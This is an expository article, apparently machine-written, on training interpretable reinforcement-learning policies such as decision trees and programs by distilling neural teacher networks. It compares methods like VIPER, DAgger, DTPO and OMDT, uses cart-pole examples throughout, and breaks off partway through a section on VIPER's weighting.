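# Training interpretable policies by imitating a black-box teacher

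## Teachers, students and interpretable policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions. In most of the field's well-known successes, from Atari games to simulated robots, the policy is a neural network. These networks can perform very well, but nobody can read a large one as a procedure, and proving anything about its behaviour is slow at best. Researchers therefore study interpretable policy classes, which are restricted sets of policies that people hope to be able to read, such as small decision trees, rule lists, linear rules and short programs.

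Simple policies of this kind are often hard to learn directly from reward, so researchers usually train a network first, the teacher, and then use it to train a simpler policy, the student. Training a policy to choose the actions a teacher would choose is called imitation learning, and when the teacher is itself a trained model, it is usually called distillation. According to *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026), most existing work on interpretable policies uses this two-step approach. The best-known example is VIPER, which extracts decision trees from networks. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced it in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018).

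### Cart-pole and the basic terms

A small control task, cart-pole, is enough to define the terms. A pole is attached to a cart by a hinge with no motor, and the agent has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart left or right along a track. A widely used version is *Cart Pole* in Gymnasium, a library of test environments.

The state, meaning what the agent observes at one moment, consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity (how fast it is turning). The agent can push the cart left or right. The reward is 1 for every time step, including the last. An episode starts with all four numbers within 0.05 of zero. It ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps. An older version stops at 200 steps, so some cart-pole scores have a maximum of 200.

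A policy, written π, takes a state s and returns an action a. Some policies return probabilities instead, say 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, and the agent draws its action from those. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects in an episode, on average:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over starting states and any other randomness, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In cart-pole, the return with γ = 1 is the number of steps the pole stays up. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a perfect 500-step episode has a return of about 99.3.

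The Q-value, Qπ(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The value Vπ(s) is the expected return when π picks the first action too. In cart-pole, suppose π is competent and the pole is almost upright. The Q-values of pushing left and pushing right are nearly equal, because the policy can correct a poor push a moment later. But if the pole is at 11.9 degrees and falling to the right, a push to the right may save it and earn, say, another 400 steps, while a push to the left ends the episode with a return of 1. Most of the difference between a good cart-pole policy and a bad one comes from how they act in states like this.

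### One task, several kinds of policy

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a standard network with two layers of 64 neurons each on this task. With four inputs and two outputs, the network has 4,610 weights and biases. To pick a push, it multiplies the state by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results, repeats both steps, and compares two final scores. A person could do this arithmetic by hand, but no step corresponds to a reason for pushing left.

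In a decision tree, each internal node compares one number in the state with a threshold and sends the state down one of two branches, and each leaf names an action. The depth is the number of tests on the longest path. Vos and Verwer show a depth-2 tree for cart-pole with four paths. If the pole leans left and is turning left, the policy pushes the cart left, which swings the pole back to the right. If the pole leans right and is turning right, it pushes right. In the other two cases, the pole is already turning back, and the policy still pushes towards the side it leans to. Taken literally, these rules reduce to "push towards the lean", and the direction of turning matters only through small differences between the tree's two nearly equal halves. The exact thresholds therefore matter a good deal, even in a policy this small.

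Vos and Verwer trained their trees directly on reward, without a teacher, and four leaves were enough for near-optimal performance. Distillation can also produce near-optimal trees. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes trees of depth 2 to 9 distilled from a deep Q-network (a network that learns Q-values) on the 200-step version. All of them reached the maximum score except the trees of depth 3.

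A linear rule weighs several inputs at once. *CDT* (2020) gives one for cart-pole: push left if wθ + θ̇ < 0, otherwise push right, where θ is the pole's angle, θ̇ its angular velocity and w a fixed weight. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first one that applies decides the action. For cart-pole it might begin "if the pole leans right and is turning right, push right", go on to the mirror case, and finish with a default for everything else. A short program can contain any of these, and it can also do intermediate calculations. The linear rule, as a program, is:

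```
def policy(position, velocity, angle, turning):
    score = w * angle + turning
    if score < 0:
        return LEFT
    return RIGHT
```

Interpretability has to be judged for each policy, because trees, rules and programs are not always easier to understand than networks. Some trees are too large to read. The trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted have 3 nodes for a variant of cart-pole, 769 for the Atari game Pong and 9,757 for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. A compact network can be easier to understand than a very deep tree, and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that the ranking of networks and trees depends on the measure of readability. The choice of inputs also affects how readable a policy is. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, distilled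 trees for a grid game in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Trees whose inputs were relations, such as whether the agent faces the key, typically needed 14 to 17 leaves. Trees that used absolute grid coordinates needed 359 to 387, and they scored zero on grids of any other size. But well-chosen inputs can also hide computation. A nine-rule list for the same game looks like common sense, but one of its terms runs a shortest-path search, and a reader has to understand or trust that code as well.

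### Explaining a teacher and replacing it

People distil policies for two purposes, which the literature often doesn't distinguish. A surrogate is an interpretable model that explains a teacher that stays in use. For example, the network keeps steering the cart, and people use the tree to understand what the network is doing. A replacement takes over from the teacher, so the tree steers the cart and the network is switched off.

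Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, explicitly want a surrogate. They look for the linear policy most similar to their expert, rather than the best linear policy, and pay particular attention to matching the expert's performance. A good surrogate should therefore reproduce the expert's flaws too. Bastani and colleagues wanted VIPER to produce policies they could prove safe, which only makes sense if the tree itself is deployed. Yet *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) classes VIPER among methods for explaining an existing agent. The same algorithm can serve either purpose, but its output must be evaluated differently in each case.

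Fidelity, or how often the student chooses the teacher's action on a stated distribution of states, is the natural test for a surrogate. The natural test for a replacement is return. A student can have high fidelity and low return, or the reverse. Garrido-Merchán distilled a cart-pole network into a list of nine rules that pushes towards the side the pole is tipping. The list agreed with the network on about 90% of held-out states but scored only about 210 out of 500, compared with the network's 490 or so, because its coarse thresholds let small errors build up over a long episode. It is a decent rough account of the network, but it should not be used to control the cart.

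The opposite case comes from another key-and-door task in the same paper. Garrido-Merchán stopped the teacher's training early, distilled the teacher into a logic program, and edited the program, keeping only the edits that raised its return. The edited program would be a poor explanation of the teacher, because the two agreed on only about 71% of states, but it reached the goal every time and got a higher return than the teacher in all fifteen runs.

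A proof about the student does not carry over to the teacher. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in testing. An automated solver then found a losing case, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and may miss. The original network did not fail in that case, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it failed elsewhere. They added one node to the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses. That proof covers only the tree, so it is worth very little if the network is still used to play the game.

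### What a teacher can supply

A teacher can help a student in four ways, and each asks for a different kind of access to the teacher.

| Help | What the student gets | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | The action the teacher would take in a given state | Its actions |
| Importance estimates | How much return depends on choosing well in that state | Q-values, or action probabilities as a stand-in |
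| A penalty for straying | A cost that grows as the student's choices depart from the teacher's | Action probabilities |
| A direction of improvement | A slightly better policy to copy next | The ability to train the network further |

Action labels turn the problem into ordinary supervised learning, fitting a tree to many pairs of states and teacher actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, needs only recorded episodes and learns only from states the teacher visited. Other methods, such as DAgger, also need the teacher's action in states the student reaches by itself, so the teacher must remain available to query. Dispoto and colleagues point out that this is a drawback when only a fixed set of past trajectories is available.

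Labels alone treat every mistake as equally bad. Dispoto and colleagues give the example of a trading policy: most of the time it hardly matters whether one buys, and then a few large price moves decide most of the profit. A small student that cannot copy everything should get those moments right. VIPER does this by giving each state the weight

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is the gap between what the teacher expects to earn and what it would earn after the worst available action. In the cart-pole example above, the weight is close to zero when the pole is upright and about 399 when it is about to fall.

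Not every teacher provides Q-values. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most common ways to train a policy network, produces action probabilities and an estimate of V but no Q-values, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues could not use this weighting with their PPO teachers. Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the teacher's action probability, and Garrido-Merchán uses the margin between the network's scores for its top two actions. Both are reasonable substitutes, but they measure how strongly the network prefers an action, and a network can strongly prefer one action even when the choice has little effect on the return.

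A penalty lets the student learn from reward and from the teacher at the same time. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, have the student act in the environment and minimize

(reinforcement learning loss) + λ × H(teacher, student)

where H is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities. If the teacher gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, H is about 0.69. If the student also gives it 0.9, H falls to its minimum, about 0.33. The coefficient λ is the teacher weight. Schmitt and colleagues want it to reach zero eventually, so that the student ends up pursuing reward alone and can overtake its teacher. The method needs the teacher's probabilities in whatever states the student visits. It also needs a student whose own probabilities shift smoothly during training, and Schmitt and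 colleagues used networks for both roles. An ordinary decision tree does not fit that description without some modification.

A frozen network can supply labels, importance estimates and penalties, but not a direction of improvement. Small changes to a network's weights change its behaviour smoothly, so an algorithm can work out which changes would raise the return. This doesn't work for a tree or a program, where a small change to a threshold usually changes no action and occasionally switches one abruptly. The workaround is to keep a network close to the student's current behaviour, train it a little further on reward, have the student copy the result, and repeat. Garrido-Merchán cites a 2019 method by Verma and colleagues that treats the search for a program as mirror descent, a family of optimization methods that take a step of improvement and then project the result back onto the set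 of permitted solutions. Here the permitted solutions are programs, and imitation is the projection step. Such a method requires a network that can be trained further, and the environment or a simulator of it, because the extra training runs on reward.

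## Why interpretable policies are hard to train without a teacher

Most work on interpretable policies starts from a teacher, but some small policies don't need one. For example, reward alone was enough to train the four-leaf cart-pole tree described above. Whether that works on other tasks depends on what makes trees and programs hard to train.

### Trees have no useful gradient

Gradient methods improve a network by moving its weights slightly in the direction that raises the return. A small change to a tree's thresholds affects few of its actions, so it gives these methods little information. Suppose a tree with a single test pushes the cart right if the pole's angle is above 0.01 and left otherwise. Moving the threshold to 0.0101 changes the action only in states whose angle lies between the two numbers. A batch of recorded play may contain no such states, and then the estimated gradient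 is zero. Gradients also can't describe a switch from testing the pole's angle to testing the cart's position, because that isn't a small change.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) adds that a new test near the top of a tree can send many states down different paths. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the states in the training data change whenever the policy does.

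Supervised learning gets around this problem with standard algorithms such as CART, which build a tree greedily by choosing at each node the test that best separates the labelled examples. But these algorithms need labels, and in reinforcement learning the right action in each state is unknown unless a teacher supplies it.

Another way around is to train a soft version of the policy, in which each test sends a state down both branches with some probability, and to harden it afterwards. The hardening can ruin the policy. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, work out by how much. Their soft policy is a mixture of many programs. Keeping one program deletes the others, whose total probability is m, and the return changes by

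1/(1 − γ) × E[ m × (Q_keep − Q_del) ]

Q_keep is the average Q-value of the actions that the surviving program would choose, Q_del is the same average for the deleted programs, and E averages over the states that the hardened program visits. The loss is therefore large when the deleted programs had a large share of the probability and chose better actions. On Ant RandomGoal, a simulated robot task, an earlier method lost much of its performance at this step and never recovered it, even though it used the second half of training for fine-tuning.

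Hu and colleagues avoid the sudden step by adding a training penalty on the mixture's entropy H, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. The deleted probability m is at most 1 − e^(−H), so at an entropy of 0.05, less than 5% is deleted. Without a teacher, their method found a cart-pole program with one if-else statement that scores the full 500. However, the program's condition uses a weighted sum of all four inputs, and weights are easier to adjust smoothly than a choice of which single input to test.

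### Building a tree by asking questions

The 2021 paper *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, by Topin and colleagues, changes the task instead of the tree. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal description of a reinforcement learning task, consisting of its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The paper adds question actions to the MDP, such as "is x at most 1?". The answers narrow a set of bounds on each feature, and taking an action from the original task resets the bounds to their widest values. Each question earns a fixed reward ζ, which determines how strongly longer trees are discouraged or encouraged.

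A deterministic policy that depends only on the bounds is a decision tree, with its questions as the internal nodes and its ordinary actions as the leaves.

Kohler and colleagues illustrate this with a two-by-two grid whose goal is at the bottom right. An agent in the top left cell starts with only the information that x and y are both between 0 and 2. It tests whether x ≤ 1, finds that it is, and moves right. The bounds then reset. It repeats the test, finds that x is now above 1, moves down, and reaches the goal. The corresponding tree has a single test, which sends the agent right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. This is the smallest tree that acts optimally from every cell.

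The policy must not see the actual coordinates, because then it would not need to query them. Kohler and colleagues point out that this makes the task partially observable, meaning that the agent has to act without seeing the full state. Agents usually cope with partial observability by remembering what they saw earlier, but a tree can't do this because it starts again from the root at every step. Training a tree in this way therefore means finding the best deterministic policy that depends only on the current observation. Littman showed in 1994 that this problem is NP-hard, even when all the transition probabilities and rewards are known, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

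I would not put much weight on NP-hardness alone if the aim is to argue for imitation.

Finding the best small tree for a set of labelled examples is also NP-hard, as *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) notes, but greedy algorithms do well at it in practice. The more specific problem with training an interpretable policy without a teacher is that standard reinforcement learning algorithms rely on properties that this task lacks.

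When an agent sees the full state, some deterministic policy is always as good as any random one. This can fail here because one observation covers several hidden states. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 0.5, the formulas for the grid give the one-test tree a value of about 74. An agent that never tests anything and chooses between right and down with equal probability gets about 98, because it soon reaches the goal and then wastes no steps on tests. Learning can drift towards such a policy, which isn't an ordinary decision tree. Q-learning, which learns Q-values by repeated small corrections, also relies on being able to improve each value without making the others worse. Here, how often the agent is in each hidden state depends on the whole policy, so changing the action for one observation can shift the values of all the others.

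### How direct training did in experiments

Kohler and colleagues first trained trees on the four-cell grid with 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, running each algorithm 100 times per value. The one-test tree is the best deterministic policy throughout this range. The most common result was a tree with no tests, which repeats one action forever and ends up at the goal from only two of the four cells.

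They then fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried a wide range of settings, with up to a million training steps per run. Q-learning found the optimal tree about 3% of the time. When it could see the coordinates, it found an optimal policy about 50% of the time, both on the plain grid and on the version with question actions. The main obstacle was therefore the hidden coordinates, not the extra actions. The 50% looks low for a grid of four cells because it includes runs with bad settings, so the gap between the two rates matters more than either rate. Algorithms that use the hidden coordinates during training, but produce a policy that doesn't need them, did somewhat better. Kohler and colleagues still judged the approach too inefficient for such a simple problem.

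A control experiment used a task in which partial observability does no harm. The agent labels four data points, and the next point is random whatever it does. Standard algorithms consistently found the best tree. This is consistent with partial observability being what makes training hard, but the control also removes the usual difficulty of planning ahead, because a task in which actions don't affect what comes next is just classification.

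The cart-pole experiment is closer to ordinary use. Topin and colleagues had reported that their method and imitation produced similarly good trees of depth 2 or less. Kohler and colleagues tried to reproduce this on the 200-step version, using 20 random seeds for each configuration. Topin and colleagues hadn't explained how they limited the depth, so Kohler and colleagues tested several ways.

With the best settings found, direct training averaged 139 with a variant of PPO and 53 with a variant of the deep Q-network (DQN). The best individual trees scored about 175 and 160, respectively, but the most frequent ones repeated a single action or the same test forever. A typical imitated tree scored 185, and the best one, from VIPER, scored 200. Imitated trees also had nearly the same structure across seeds. Direct training could find a good tree, but not reliably.

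An older comparison by Bastani and colleagues also favors distillation over direct training. Their version of fitted Q-iteration retrains a tree policy at every step, using a network that estimates Q-values. After 200,000 episodes of cart-pole, it had reached only 104.3 out of 200, while a three-node tree distilled from a network scored the full 200. This is strong evidence against that algorithm but weaker evidence against direct training in general, because newer direct methods handle cart-pole easily.

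### Making policy gradients work on trees

Vos and Verwer call their method decision tree policy optimization, or DTPO. It never computes a gradient with respect to the tree's thresholds. It computes one with respect to the tree's outputs, and then fits a new tree to the improved outputs:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.
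3. For each visited state, shift the action probabilities in the direction that the policy gradient indicates. If a push to the left went well where the tree gave it a probability of 0.5, the new target might be 0.7.
4. Fit a new tree to these targets with an ordinary greedy algorithm, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
5. Repeat 1,500 times, regularly testing a version that always takes the most probable action, and return the best such version.

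The method in effect makes its own labels from reward. It needs large batches because each new tree replaces the old one completely, and any behaviour the batch doesn't cover is lost. Although it has no teacher, it still uses a neural network during training, as a critic that predicts returns. The network is not part of the final policy.

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, limiting both to 16 leaves. The amounts of experience were similar, about 15 million steps each, including the training of VIPER's teacher. VIPER had the higher average on ten tasks and DTPO on seven, though several of the differences were tiny. Some of the larger ones were:

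| Task | DQN teacher | Tree imitating it (VIPER) | Tree trained on reward (DTPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, maximum 500 | 306 | 367 | 494 |
| Pendulum with two actions | −154 | −207 | −628 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Navigation in a 3D grid | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

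In frozen lake, the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes and earns a reward only if it reaches the far side. DTPO did badly there, while imitation did about as well as its teacher. On cart-pole, 3D navigation and the tiger game, imitation did badly because the teacher did. A PPO network scored 493, 53 and 1.00 on those three tasks, so a better choice of teacher might have closed most of the gap. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, the teacher was nearly perfect but the tree copied it poorly, so training on reward had a real advantage.

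Marton and colleagues stay closer to ordinary network training. At each node, their method, SYMPOL, stores a score and a threshold for every feature. When the policy acts, each node tests only its highest-scoring feature and gives a hard yes or no. When the algorithm computes gradients, it uses a straight-through operator, which treats these hard choices as if they were smooth. The gradient is only approximate, but the policy is a real decision tree throughout training and needs no hardening at the end.

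Training is still unstable, so SYMPOL collects more experience per update as training goes on, increases the batch size, and shrinks some of the parameters so that nodes can still change which feature they test. Like DTPO, it has a neural critic. Kohler and colleagues take the need for such measures as a sign of how hard direct training is. That seems fair, although they also recommend methods of this kind, with a tree shape fixed in advance, for future work.

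*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL was consistently among the best interpretable models on control tasks, with significantly higher rewards than other tree methods on several of them. Marton and colleagues also stress that SYMPOL's trees have about 50 nodes on average, against 1,000 for VIPER. This is a little unfair to VIPER, which needed only three nodes for cart-pole. Deciding which method is better requires comparing final trees of equal size. The performance lost in going from a network to a tree doesn't settle the question, because a distilled tree can be worse than its teacher and still beat a tree trained on reward.

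### Searching for the best tree

If the tree is small enough, an algorithm can search for the best one and prove that it has found it. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, do this with a method called OMDT. It requires a complete model of the task, including every transition probability. The main variable is x(s, a), the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and the method maximizes

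Σ x(s, a) × R(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. One set of constraints makes the visits consistent with the task: the agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there, after discounting. Another set forces the actions to come from a tree, with one test per node and one action per leaf. A standard solver for mixed-integer linear programs then searches for the best solution. As it runs, it also lowers an upper limit on what any tree of that size could achieve, and when the two meet, the tree is provably optimal.

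To test imitation without teacher error, Vos and Verwer gave VIPER the exact optimal policy and its Q-values as a teacher. They limited both VIPER and OMDT to trees of depth 3, or eight leaves, and scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is the best possible policy of any size. After two hours, OMDT was better on eight of the 13 tasks, tied on three and worse on two. On the 12 × 12 frozen lake, it scored 0.68 and VIPER scored 0.19. VIPER had used some of its leaves on a region that the teacher often crosses but the small tree rarely reaches.

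Imitation seems to lose most when the limit on tree size is tight. In one task, the right action depends on an exclusive-or of two coordinates, so no single test is useful alone and greedy tree algorithms struggle. With eight leaves, VIPER scored 0.34 on this task, while OMDT scored 1.00. But with 16 leaves, in the DTPO experiments, VIPER scored 997 out of 1,000 on the exclusive-or task and almost matched its teacher on the 12 × 12 lake. DTPO and VIPER also performed about equally well with 128 leaves.

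OMDT is limited by computation. It solved the 4 × 4 lake, with 16 states, in two seconds, but proved optimality on only seven of the 13 tasks within two hours. On tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, it reached 0.43, while VIPER reached 0.80.

SPOT is meant to speed up this kind of search, but it also needs a complete model. It calculates the values of states under the current tree, searches for the tree that makes the best one-step choices given those values, and repeats. Because each round treats the values as fixed, the calculations for different states can run in parallel. For one round on a task with 4,093 states, a standard solver took 11,528 seconds and SPOT's search took 16 seconds.

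Xiong and colleagues tested SPOT on tasks with up to 7,958 states, at depths 3 and 4. At depth 3, with an hour for each method, SPOT on its own beat OMDT on five of nine tasks, mostly by small margins. On some of the other four, SPOT did much better when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. The reported gain of more than 1,200% on one task is a rise from 0.05 to 0.64, which is large, but the low starting value inflates the percentage.

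Xiong and colleagues did not compare SPOT with imitation, so their results are evidence about the speed of search, not the value of a teacher. SPOT's guarantee is also narrower than OMDT's. Each round finds the best tree for that round, but the proof that the whole process reaches an optimal policy holds only if a tree of the permitted size can represent one. In principle, SPOT weights each state by how often the current tree visits it, but the experiments set all these weights to 1 for simplicity. This could bring back the problem VIPER had on the frozen lake, where the tree uses leaves on states it never reaches.

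*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) presents an algorithm that needs only a simulator, though the simulator must be deterministic. The algorithm works through every tree up to a chosen size, using a fixed list of thresholds and a given set of starting states. The number of trees grows very quickly with depth. With ten thresholds for each of cart-pole's four inputs, there are about a million possible full trees of depth 2 and about 42 trillion of depth 3.

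The algorithm skips most candidate trees by using results from earlier runs. Suppose a node tests whether a feature is at least 1, and the lowest value that passed the test in any run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would change nothing, so the search goes straight to 3. For trees of depth 2 on cart-pole, this cut the number of trees it had to run from 2.2 million to 49,000. In another experiment, the search took about 0.1 seconds when it allowed three tests per tree and about 40 seconds when it allowed six. Some of the trees it found balanced the pole for 10,000 steps, 20 times the usual limit.

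The guarantee covers only the listed thresholds and starting states, and the experiments used either one starting state or 100. Demirović and colleagues chose not to compare their method with imitation, because the two make such different assumptions. That is reasonable, but it means we don't know how often imitation would have found an equally good tree. The results of Bastani and colleagues suggest that it often would have, at least on cart-pole.

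### What a teacher buys

A teacher helps most in tasks that are too large to search. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree earned a return of 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, and no search method has produced a tree near that size. However, the tree is far too big to read, and smaller ones do worse even with a teacher. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed distilled trees up to 1,024 leaves. These trees performed about as well as their teachers on most tasks but fell far short on half-cheetah and on a simulated walking robot.

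On smaller tasks, the main benefit of a teacher is reliability. The network explores, and fitting a tree to its decisions is a routine supervised problem that gives similar results from run to run. But the tree's quality depends on how good the teacher is and how well a small tree can copy it.

A teacher is unnecessary when the task has at most a few thousand states, its model is known, and a tree of about depth 3 is good enough, since OMDT can often find such a tree and sometimes prove it is the best. A teacher is also unnecessary for deterministic simulators with only a few inputs, where exhaustive search takes seconds or minutes. DTPO and SYMPOL are also reasonable choices for tasks like cart-pole. When the environment is larger or random and no model is available, it makes sense to train one tree by imitation and another of the same size directly, then keep whichever earns the higher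 return. The 17-task comparison gives no simple rule for predicting which tree will do better, beyond first checking whether the teacher performs well.

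## How a student learns from the teacher's decisions

The simplest way to copy a network is behaviour cloning, which fits the student to recorded states and the actions the teacher took in them. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, still uses this method. It fits CART trees to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes of teacher play and counts every disagreement with the teacher as one error.

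This is cheap, but the student may later have to act in states that the teacher never visited.

### Why small errors compound

Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the teacher's states, an episode lasts T steps, and each step is worth at most 1. The chance of at least one mistake in an episode is then at most εT. After a mistake, the student may end up somewhere the teacher never went, where the training data give no guidance. In the worst case it loses all the remaining reward, which is at most T. Multiplying the two gives

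lost return ≤ εT²

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) takes this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. With ε = 0.01, or 99% agreement with the teacher, and T = 200, the bound is 400. A student playing 200-step cart-pole can't lose more than 200 steps, so the bound is useless here. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 10 steps, the student would have to agree with the teacher on 99.975% of its states.

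The bound is pessimistic, but the true loss can still be large. If each action had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and every wrong action ended the episode, the average episode would last only about 87 of the 200 steps. Ross and colleagues cite an example of a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, so a wrong item makes the following ones wrong too. With the same ε and T, their formula gives about 76 mistakes, compared with two if mistakes didn't carry over.

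More teacher data doesn't necessarily help. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues trained a linear steering rule on laps driven by a person. Extra laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were all very similar and contained almost no examples of recovering from a bad position. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The student sometimes ran into an obstacle and got stuck, because the recordings never included Mario standing right against one.

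### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, gets labels for the states that the student reaches. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Record some teacher episodes and fit a first student to them.
2. Let the current student play. In every state it reaches, record what the teacher would have done, but carry out the student's action.
3. Add these new pairs to all the earlier ones, and fit a new student to the whole collection.
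4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the student that does best in validation.

If Mario gets stuck against a wall in round 2, the data for round 3 will include that position with the label "jump". The old data is still needed, because a student fitted only to the latest round's data could lose the ability to handle other situations.

In an optional variant, the teacher takes over some of the steps in the early rounds. This prevents a very poor first student from filling the dataset with states that a better one would never reach. It made little difference in Mario, where the student travelled an average of 3,030 with this variant and 2,980 without it, on stages about 4,250 long. In the kart game, DAgger's student almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15.

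DAgger helped much less in a handwriting task, where the student reads a word one letter at a time and uses its previous guess as an input. Character accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The student's earlier decisions affect only a small part of the input, so errors have little chance to compound.

DAgger's bound uses a number u, which is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. To see where the bound comes from, imagine a student that plays the first t steps and then hands control to the teacher. Letting the student play one more step changes the result only if it disagrees with the teacher at that step, and then by at most u. Going from zero student steps to T student steps takes T such changes, so

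lost return ≤ uTε

where ε is now the disagreement rate on the student's own states. If the teacher can undo any mistake at a cost of two steps, then ε = 0.01 and T = 200 give a bound of 4 instead of 400. But if a single action can lose the whole episode, u is 200 and the bound is back at 400. Since u is a maximum over all the states that the student reaches, one dangerous state is enough to spoil it.

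For DAgger itself, ε is the error of the best policy in the student's class on the states from all the rounds, and the bound has a small additional term. So DAgger can't produce a good student if the class contains no good policy. The proof also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a strongly convex training loss, which decision trees don't have.

### When it is worth querying the teacher

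*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if it minimizes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action. This weakens what was long the standard argument for DAgger, the comparison between T² and uT.

Adding up the log loss over an episode gives minus the logarithm of the probability that the student would have made all of the teacher's choices. Minimizing it therefore fits whole episodes at once. With n recorded episodes from a deterministic teacher, and a student class of |Π| policies, the lost return is at most about

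R × log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible return. The older analysis has an extra factor of T. For a class of a million policies, 1,000 episodes and R = T = 200, the new bound is about 3 steps and the old one about 550, ignoring constants. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the teacher can improve on log-loss cloning in the worst case. They cloned teachers for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varied the length of the episodes, and found that the loss, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with length.

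These results assume that the student's class contains the teacher. Zhang, Gai and colleagues tested this case with language models in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026). They trained each teacher by reinforcement learning and started the student from the same base model. Cloning matched the teacher on an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of maths problems, and querying the teacher on the student's own answers improved neither accuracy nor training speed. In their theory, querying does help when the student cannot represent the teacher, as is usually the case for a small tree. A 2025 benchmark of interpretable policies by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues also found cloning weaker than DAgger.

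Noise in the teacher's actions is another reason to query the teacher. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher that follows a good policy but, with probability η at each step, draws its action from a noise distribution instead. The student should match the good policy without the noise.

With recorded episodes only, the amount of data required can grow as (1 − η)^−(T+2). If noise corrupts 5% of actions (η = 0.05) and an episode has 200 steps (T = 200), this factor is about 32,000. Only about one episode in 28,500 finishes without a corrupted action, so the recordings contain very little about the late states that a clean policy would reach. If the student plays instead, it can reach those states and ask for labels there, and each label has a 95% chance of coming from the good policy. The required number of episodes then grows at most with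 T². Recordings are adequate when noise corrupts about one action per episode or fewer. At η = 0.005, which averages one corrupted action per 200-step episode, the factor is less than 3.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With a clean teacher, the student learned fastest by cloning. They then corrupted each of the teacher's tokens with probability 0.2, along with everything after the first error. The student learned nothing from cloning or from standard on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores answers that the student has sampled at random. With their variant, the student reached perfect accuracy. It always chooses its most probable token while generating, so its randomness doesn't add to the teacher's errors.

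On school maths problems, the noisy teacher's sampling temperature was raised until it got 0% of the answers right. One version of the method still learned something from this teacher, while cloning and standard distillation stayed at zero. With the clean teacher, every querying method clearly beat cloning, but the student in that test was about a quarter of the teacher's size, so noise was not the only possible reason for the gap.

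Little of this probably applies, at least directly, to trees that copy control networks. Most people switch off a network's randomness before distilling it, which leaves little noise to remove. The remaining mistakes also differ from those in the theory, which assumes that the teacher gives the good policy's action with probability at least 1 − η in every state. A deterministic network that is wrong in some state gives the same wrong answer every time. Most of the theorems also assume that the student knows how the noise behaves. The better reason to query the network when distilling it into a tree is that the tree will make its own mistakes.

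### VIPER's weights

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, although its bound shows that some wrong actions can do far more harm than others. Bastani and colleagues built VIPER to take these differences into account.

They start from an exact identity. Let the student's loss in state s be the value the teacher expects there minus the Q-value of the student's action:

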